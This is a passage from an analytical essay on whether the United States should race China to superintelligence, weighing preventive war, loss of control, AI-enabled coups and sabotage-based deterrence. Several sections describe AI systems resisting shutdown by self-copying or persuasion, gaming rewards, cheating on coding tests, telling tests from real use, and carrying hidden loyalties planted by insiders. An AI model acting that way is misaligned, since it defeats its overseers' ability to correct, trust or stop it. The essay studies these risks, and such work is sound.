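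China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that AI companies everywhere use distillation and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

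Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a report published by AsiaOne. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official had a reason to stress copying, and the other two may have had reasons to play it down, so the evidence does not settle how large the effect was.

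The documents do show how distillation works. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Reuters found in a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents that military researchers have also used distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

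This is fairly good evidence that American AI capabilities spread to rivals even when nobody steals the weights, but weaker evidence that the American lead would vanish in a race to ASI. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, as AsiaOne notes. It also cannot begin until the leading model exists. If the first ASI could disarm China within weeks, China would gain little by starting to copy it after that. A secret government project would also sell no access, so it would have no customers who could copy its answers.

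The dispute also makes the readers' point about DeepSeek less convincing. DeepSeek quoted training costs of $5.6 million, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. If they are right, DeepSeek is much better evidence that a company can follow others cheaply than that a hidden project could lead cheaply.

The United States is now trying to stop the leak. The agencies advised companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and in November Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. These steps make sense for a country that wants to keep its lead, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning they also take away peaceful ways for China to keep up. That matters little while China is worried about ordinary commercial AI, but it would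 be serious if China's leaders came to believe that the next American model would be decisive.

### Objections to the argument

Katzke and Futerman criticize the race using its supporters' own assumptions, so their argument applies only to people who share those assumptions. Some readers suspected that policymakers had in mind something less dramatic than a decisive weapon, such as an economy that grew tenfold while competitors stayed locked out. In that case, China would resent falling so far behind, but it would still have its missiles and could wait rather than attack.

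Even an advocate with these modest expectations has reason to worry about an attack, because an attack would depend on what China believed. If Chinese leaders thought ASI would cancel their deterrent, the United States could provoke an attack even if American officials thought ASI would mainly raise productivity. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire. The danger of attack is therefore a problem even for some advocates to whom the internal critique does not apply.

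Timing is a harder problem for the argument, because rivals would have little warning of the sudden leap that would make ASI decisive. Until the leap, the American project would have produced only very good AI of a familiar kind, and after it, an attack would come too late.

China would therefore have to act on a forecast. The missile strike in the earlier example had an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of escalation. With those odds, attacking would be less dangerous than waiting only if China put the chance of decisive American ASI above about 24 percent. A government seems unlikely to become that confident just by counting data centres. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Amodei's public statement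 in September that AI was helping to build its successors might count as an early sign. Whether China could use such a sign would depend on whether it came weeks or years before ASI.

This makes a well-timed attack less likely, but it does not make racing safe. A government that has to guess may attack a project that would have failed anyway.

China would also risk attack if it raced to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. It would be just as strange to assume that China could get there without provoking the United States. If the United States held back from the race, it would still have its missiles, aircraft and hackers, and on the premises of those who advocate racing, it would have an overwhelming reason to use them. This counts against their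 claim that China would then win.

Advocates of racing therefore need to explain why the threat of attack would not stop a Chinese project. If they say such threats are generally too weak to stop anyone, that also answers Katzke and Futerman. If they say the threats are strong, a Chinese victory becomes less likely and the United States has less need to race. Their best reply is probably that China could hide its project better than the United States could, which is why the steelworks objection matters. Some authors have based a deterrence proposal on the two countries' shared vulnerability.

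Finally, an advocate of racing can admit that it is dangerous and still think it better than letting China win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the argument that if China will race whatever happens, most of the dangers of a race already exist, and an American project might add only a little to them while making a Chinese victory much less likely. They answer that no state can be certain its opponent will race, and that a state which refrains makes its opponent less likely to do so. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain.

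The reply changes the calculation in the earlier example, where the United States weighed a 10 percent risk of losing control if it built against a 20 percent risk from holding back. There, holding back became the safer choice if building carried a chance of war above about 11 percent. That assumed holding back carried no risk of war. If holding back carried a 10 percent chance of war, perhaps because the United States might have to attack a Chinese project, it would be safer only if the chance of war from building exceeded 20 percent.

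Roussel and colleagues show more formally that danger alone need not stop a race. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly equal and fear the other's victory more than the catastrophe, both race, even if they know the race will probably end in ruin. Neither state can attack the other's project in the model. Adding that option would make racing more dangerous, but a government that feared Chinese domination enough could still race.

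## Loss of control and concentrated power after a state avoids war

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the United States races to ASI and China either holds back or attacks and fails, the United States could still lose in two ways. It might be unable to control the system it had built. Or it might keep control, and the handful of people who gave the system its orders might use it against their own country. They describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as three successive barriers, all of which a state has to get past to win. A state with a three-in-four chance of passing each barrier would have about a 42 percent chance of passing all three.

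That sum treats the barriers as independent, but steps that help with one often make another harder. Secrecy protects a project from spying and bombing, but it also keeps out researchers who might notice a fault in the system and legislators who might notice a plot. A pause for safety tests gives a rival more time to attack. An engineer worried about loss of control would want a system that obeys every order, but such a system would also help someone planning a coup.

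### Why a decisive system would be harder to control

Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katzke and Futerman argue only that anyone who expects ASI to be decisive should also expect a loss of control to be more likely and more damaging.

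The damage would be greater because a system able to overwhelm every other army could also overwhelm its owner's army. Nuclear weapons need people to launch them, whereas much of the military value of ASI would come from its ability to act by itself. Its operators also couldn't count on being able to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues point out that a shutdown would thwart almost any goal the system had, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent one, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running.

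This could happen without the system hating anyone. Developers train AI partly with rewards, which stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Even when the rewards are right, developers can see what a system does in training but not why. Many goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then very different behaviour elsewhere. Whatever the goal, more power and resources usually help to achieve it.

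Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI powerful enough to be decisive is likely to escape control because of how fast it would be developed. It would have to beat every other advanced AI system as well as existing armies, so it probably requires extremely rapid progress, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research. At that pace, a control method that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and engineers would have little time to invent another. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. If they did, a laboratory's models would advance by two and a half years' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, during a three-month test of a control method.

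The point about damage is close to true by definition. The point about likelihood is weaker, because a short time may still be enough. Speed matters less if today's methods for controlling AI turn out to work on much stronger systems. But an advocate of racing cannot easily believe both that ASI will arrive suddenly enough to disarm China and that it will arrive gradually enough for engineers to fix its faults as they appear.

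### How a race cuts into safety

Katzke and Futerman add that a race would move money and people from control research to making AI more capable. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a model to explain why even rational competitors would do this. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees disaster, and 1, which removes the risk. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so teams of equal skill take no precautions. With an enmity of 1, each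 team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 because the team behind is less willing to gamble.

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's skill. A team that knows a rival is just behind will cut safety precautions to stay ahead, while a team that is unsure has less reason to. This complicates Kreps's proposal that rivals watch each other's progress, because that openness might prevent a war caused by misunderstanding but also make both sides more careless.

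The model assumes that making AI safer slows its development. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage gives some evidence that this is true among companies. By 2025, the documents that leading companies published with new models typically described external testing that lasted days or weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more of the faults they could have found before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several companies' coding tools cheated on programming problems. Brundage also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did.

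A government that believed its survival depended on finishing first would have a stronger reason to cut corners than any company has. Unlike a company, it could also merge the country's laboratories into one project, which would end the race between them but not the race with China.

### Speed and alignment in 2026

When Katzke and Futerman wrote, rapid progress driven by automated research was mostly a forecast. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published measurements that make it look much more plausible. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They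 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

Two other METR studies support this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave models tasks that people had also done, and rated each task by how long the people took. In METR's original version of this test, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's published figures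 on how well its models predict unseen text before any further training. The models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

That last figure may overstate the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, part of the jump was catching up and might not continue.

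Researchers also disagree about how far AI will accelerate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he previously thought, but considers a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable". He reasons that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet limited the gains from more research labour, but still might.

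For Katzke and Futerman's argument, these figures are better evidence that time is short than that a decisive advantage is coming. A doubling of speed is not a sudden leap, and if several developers speed up together, none of them pulls ahead. The control problem gets harder whether or not anyone pulls ahead, because it depends on how fast AI changes.

Alignment has not obviously kept up. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, judged that current systems still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. It also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before, which makes good test results less reassuring. An incident that summer, which METR investigated, involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was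 evidently the attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September. Rendall and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident did not involve a superintelligence, but the agents showed on a small scale the behaviour that would be disastrous in a system no army could stop.

The developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment is a reason never to let AI improve itself without human oversight. In May, the outside reviewer METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about overall risk. METR assessed the August report more favorably in its *Review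 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up its own development.

### Whether racing could make ASI safer

Advocates respond that the country in front has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead depends on this idea, and the 2016 model supports it, since the leader's safety level rises directly with its lead. But the model's leader uses its whole advantage for safety because it knows exactly how large that advantage is. A real government would have to estimate its lead despite secrecy, while its rival tried to shorten it by theft. The government would also have to want to use that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took that willingness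 for granted, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether ASI would be aligned.

Using the lead for safety also brings back the danger of war, because while the United States paused just short of ASI, China would face a project that was close to success and still open to attack. A lead long enough to make ASI safe might also convince China that it had lost while it still had time to attack, and a lead too short to alarm China would leave little time for safety. Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid this problem by having the United States offer China a settlement during the pause, so his safety plan depends on a promise of restraint that China would have trouble believing.

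Another reply is that safety researchers need the most advanced models. This is partly right, because researchers could not study how models behave when they suspect a test until some models could suspect one, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems stronger than today's. But this is a reason to build advanced models and study them, which a country can do without rushing to build the next ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed roughly this approach. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's training figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands. A government in a race would be very unlikely to give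 its rival the same information.

So far, the gains from AI are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. This gives reason to doubt that AI will speed up safety research as much as everything else, as an advocate might argue it will. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing evaluations is only one kind of safety work, and models may soon improve at it. But if AI can make AI stronger before it can assess whether AI is safe, automation will leave safety research further behind for a while, and a race would push countries through that period as fast as possible.

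The most serious reply is that a careless rival would be worse. If China would build ASI with fewer precautions, and losing control of it would kill Americans too, an American project with imperfect safety might be less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues take this worry seriously. When many actors can each take a risk that falls on everyone, the least cautious may decide the outcome. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

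Whether this justifies a race depends partly on how the race affects China's caution. In the 2016 model, a team that sees its competitor speed up has less room for safety, so an American race could produce the careless Chinese project that Americans feared. If an uncontrolled Chinese ASI would endanger Americans, the United States also has a reason to help Chinese engineers learn how to prevent one. Brundage similarly says that neither country has an interest in the other losing control of its systems entirely. A racing government might still refuse to share control methods with its rival, because many of them also make a system more useful.

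### From power over other states to power over citizens

Racing advocates want the United States to win because it is a democracy. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they object that whoever controlled a system strong enough to dominate other states would also dominate their fellow citizens. The controller might be one company, the leader of a government project, or part of the national security establishment. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

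The danger at home would come more from the ability of ASI to replace soldiers, police and officials than from its ability to defeat foreign armies. A would-be dictator has always needed such people to arrest judges and run ministries, and they can refuse. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and President Truman did not become a dictator, but an atomic bomb cannot do these people's work. Most advocates can hardly deny that ASI could, since they expect it to do nearly all cognitive work, and Aschenbrenner himself feared a dictator with robotic soldiers and police.

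Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They describe three routes:

- A head of state could fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person, and nobody would be left to disobey an unlawful order.
- Someone inside a developer could give its systems a hidden loyalty. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems that ran the military.
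- A small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, with better strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone who might resist.

A race would make each of these easier by giving the armed forces a reason to adopt AI quickly, the developer a reason to let AI do most of the research, and the government a reason to keep its best system secret.

In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) consider ASI within the republican tradition of constitutional theory, which tries to protect the public by ensuring that no one holds unlimited power. Courts, elections, a free press and divided government all work because each can check the others. Deudney and Singh compare the powers of ASI to those traditionally ascribed to gods, and it is hard to see what could check such a system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if no limit would work, the best available result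 might be "enlightened despotism".

Katzke and Futerman make this part of their case sound more certain than it is. They think even a successful race would be unlikely to leave liberal democracy intact, but they give no way to estimate the chance of a coup, and many officials with the means to seize power have never tried. An advocate of racing can answer that a Chinese victory would make authoritarian rule certain, while an American one would only risk it. The coup argument is also weaker for the purely defensive state that Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere, because a coup would end American democracy but not the American state. It is strongest against people who want to race in order to save democracy, including Aschenbrenner and, in 2024, Amodei. It may also worry China's leaders, since the head of a Chinese ASI project could overthrow them too.

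### Democratic checks in a fast, secret project

Advocates could reply that the United States should build the checks into the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes in some detail how to do this. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, even if the most senior leaders ordered it. Independent auditors would search the systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several separate bodies would have access to the most capable AI, so that no single group could use it against the rest.

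Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an acceptable ASI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, like a soldier who refuses an illegal order. This complicates control, because engineers who fear a rogue AI want it to accept correction from people, while constitutional lawyers would want it to resist correction from the wrong people. The system would need to distinguish a lawful correction from an attempted coup, perhaps in a crisis where both sides claimed to be defending the constitution. Someone would have to decide in advance how it should judge, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for the necessary work in law, political philosophy and system design.

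Secrecy is at least as large an obstacle as haste. All of these safeguards require several independent groups to know what the project can do, but protecting it from Chinese spies means informing as few people as possible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how this conflict might affect outside review. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it unusual access to internal data but, according to the report, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A wartime government would have even more reason to avoid helping rivals, and it would not need to invite outside reviewers.

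Secret oversight is possible in principle. Congressional committees supervise American intelligence agencies behind closed doors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted METR study. But Congress can demand documents only about a project it has heard of. In 1944 the Roosevelt administration told a handful of congressional leaders about the atomic bomb so that they could arrange funding, and most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Congress set up civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, a year after the bomb was used. That delay was tolerable because the bomb gave nobody the means to stop Congress from acting. ASI could give someone those means, so the checks would have to be in place before the system was working.

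## Deterrence by sabotage and promises of restraint as alternatives

Because of the danger of preventive attack, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build ASI. Some who accept the danger would instead use the threat of attack to stop anyone from making a bid for dominance. Others who accept it would have the leading state convince its rivals that they don't need to attack.

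### How mutual sabotage is meant to keep the peace

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival dominance. If the rival lost control of its system, other countries might not survive, and if it kept control, it could threaten them all. A government that expected sabotage would see little point in trying for dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it was already taking shape.

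The main trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI only assists. They consider a recursion the most plausible way for one state to pull far ahead, and also a plausible way for that state to lose control of its AI.

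An attacker would begin with mild measures and escalate if they failed. It might secretly sabotage a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. At each stage the other government would have a chance to back down.

For this to work, rivals must be able to detect a recursion and reach the machines running it. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, for now. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Under MAIM, governments would try to preserve this vulnerability. They would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also put data centres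 far from towns, regularly discuss what they would not tolerate, and eventually accept inspections. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can spy on a project and hack it has less reason to bomb it.

Katzke and Futerman describe the same threat, but they see an attack as a disaster that racing would bring on, and they want a treaty to remove the reason for it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat itself to enforce the limit, with or without a treaty, while both countries continue to develop AI at a slower pace. In practice the two positions may lead to similar outcomes, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept verified limits once they fear sabotage, and doubt that wary rivals would agree to a halt unless they could detect and stop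 violations. The difference matters most if negotiations fail, because MAIM would still give governments a way to slow each other down, but only if they were willing to carry out some of the attacks that Katzke and Futerman want to prevent.

### Whether AI deterrence can work like nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive for it to retaliate, and they will very probably reach their targets. Warheads do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM has no clear line to cross, no reliable view of the rival's progress, no sure way to identify an attacker and no shared understanding of the rules. They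 consider it doubtful that MAIM has the other three features.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. States would act before a rival succeeded, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, and the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the objection about surviving weapons better than the one about identifying attackers, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. American officials could hardly heed the warning if they mistook it for a technical fault or the work of criminals.

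The lack of a clear line is a bigger problem. A state could approach ASI in steps too small to justify an attack individually, a tactic known as salami slicing. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that a recursion is about the latest trigger a state could choose. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research, and developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign government would know even less. Abecassis also points out that a state would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, while MAIM's supporters expect the threat to secure those inspections.

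Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, and that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the power grid.

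The acceleration of AI research in 2026 gives each side some support. It has been gradual and public enough for China to notice. But even METR, working inside the company with its help, could only roughly estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. A Chinese intelligence agency would have much worse evidence for deciding whether to recommend an attack.

A state monitoring a rival's AI project could overestimate or underestimate its progress. Jason Ross Arnold gives examples in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made far better use of them. China might also spread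 false information to seem further behind than it was. A state that spies on a rival's project can also steal its secrets, so the rival may treat even defensive surveillance as part of the race.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. If there is any chance that the attack will fail or never come, defiance looks like the better choice. The threat can make giving in the better choice only if an attack would harm the state more than losing the programme would, or if giving in brings some benefit, such as an equal halt by the rival.

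Abecassis doubts that sabotage could destroy an AI programme. A developer whose training run had been corrupted could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and the machines that run AI are more varied and more spread out. In the war games Abecassis describes, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. But if sabotage only causes delay, an attacker who wanted to deter a determined rival would have to threaten something beyond the AI programme, which would make the confrontation much more dangerous.

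According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. The threat might lead it to choose safer methods over a recursion. If it hardened its data centres and rejected inspections anyway, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

Delaying the American project may be enough for China, since ASI would be decisive only for a state that was well ahead. But China would have to use the delay to catch up, and the United States would then have its own reason to sabotage the Chinese project. The likely result, as in the war games, is that both countries race and attack each other, which is not what Hendrycks and his co-authors mean by stability.

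In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later RAND essay, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack might be too risky, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Delaney later quantified the whole argument, estimating a chance of about 25 percent that China would sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by six months and that the United States would then back down. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 percent that China would carry out the sabotage but the United States would not back down.

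The RAND researchers worried most that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses MAIM with the race it is supposed to manage, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without it. They are partly right, because China would have a reason to attack an American project even if nobody had written about MAIM.

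The comparison with the Cold War counts against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Strategic stability then depended on each superpower protecting its missiles from a first strike. Under MAIM, each side would leave exposed the AI projects that its rival would gain by destroying, and would have to prepare to strike first itself.

Abecassis would set the trigger for sabotage much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers large amounts of computing power in one place. Both are easier to monitor than research, and an attack at that stage would leave the rival less to rebuild with. But the threat would then prevent advanced AI altogether, and some of its benefits would be lost. This arrangement is close to the agreement Katzke and Futerman want, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

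### Making an attack less tempting

The RAND researchers' proposals go in the opposite direction from MAIM. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and above all make itself less vulnerable by dispersing and hardening data centres and protecting power, water and communications. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

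Hendrycks and Khoja worry that hardening data centres would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, while Mazarr thinks it would remove the temptation to attack. Who is right depends on how ASI arrives. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly and in many small steps, with large gains in some fields, while discoveries in others need years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. In that case no single project would be worth a war, and a protected data centre would be a poor target. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive weapon in months, a rival that saw the United States burying its data centres might attack before the construction was finished.

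Mazarr admits that fear of a sudden change could be as dangerous as the change itself. But in Mazarr's reading, most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. A promise not to attack is easy to keep under those conditions. It would be much harder to keep if Chinese leaders came to expect such a moment, because they would have to let the United States finish building superintelligence.

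### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

China would therefore also want a promise from the United States about what it would do with ASI. Aschenbrenner proposed one, but nothing would have held the United States to it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, address this problem by asking how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten a rival's survival, even if it could easily do so. Their argument does not depend on ASI being decisive, because a rival's fear of it might be enough to cause a war. They see restraint as serving American interests too. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory because it wanted to avoid a war.

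One approach is to use costly signals, which are sacrifices large enough that a rival might take them as evidence of a state's intentions. A state that mobilises its troops in a crisis, for example, shows its resolve. Restraint is harder to show. Suppose the United States gave up something valuable today to prove that it was peaceful. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would make the same sacrifice, because it would have even more to gain from being left alone until ASI was ready. Patell and Guest conclude that a rival learns almost nothing from a sacrifice that a state makes regardless of what it does later.

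A penalty for breaking the promise could work better, if it were large enough. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government gains *V* from using ASI to dominate its rival and pays a penalty *m* if it has promised not to. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If dominance is worth 100 and the penalty is 30, an aggressive government promises restraint, waits, and breaks its word for a gain of 70. If the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive government has no reason to break its word, so China does not need to know which kind it is dealing with. (A promise can also tell the two kinds apart, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight immediately than own ASI and leave it unused.)

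The usual penalties for breaking a promise are far too small to enforce restraint. Other countries can refuse to trade or cooperate with a state that breaks its word, but a state with ASI might not need them. American voters might not mind a broken promise to China if they thought they had benefited. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem: once a state has ASI, it has far more to gain from dominance and can bear far larger penalties.

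They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a government's intentions change. Voters may replace a president who sincerely promised restraint, or that president may want more once dominance is within reach. China would have no record of how American leaders behave with that much power. A promise by the present government would also be worth little if someone used the ASI to seize power from it, a danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in their report on AI-enabled coups.

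### Ways to make the promise binding

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could raise the penalty by placing something valuable in the hands of a third party. For example, it might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This might fail, because a state made vastly richer by ASI could accept the loss or take the chips back by force. But if the host acted as soon as it saw an attack, the United States would have to overcome the host and the rival at the same time.

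The other approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes domination difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening capabilities, or that refused to use them against other states no matter who gave the order. It could also build weapons that fired only in response to an attack, or missiles that disabled themselves on entering a rival's airspace. The missiles would be easier to trust than the retaliatory weapons, because they would only have to detect their own location, not who had started a war.

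A US promise to build AI that refuses to design weapons would be hard to keep and to verify. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. China would have to confirm that the systems it knew about had the right limits and that the United States had no secret systems. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them, or help create a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that each system would pass on to the next, but this would require building AI that resists changes to its goals, and the ability to change those goals is one of the main protections against losing control.

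Some of the proposals would require no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. These would need to cover private companies too, since Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would have to cover short operations. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and a strike by AI-enabled weapons might be over in an afternoon. New rules for secret AI weapons could alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were close.

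### How uncertainty helps

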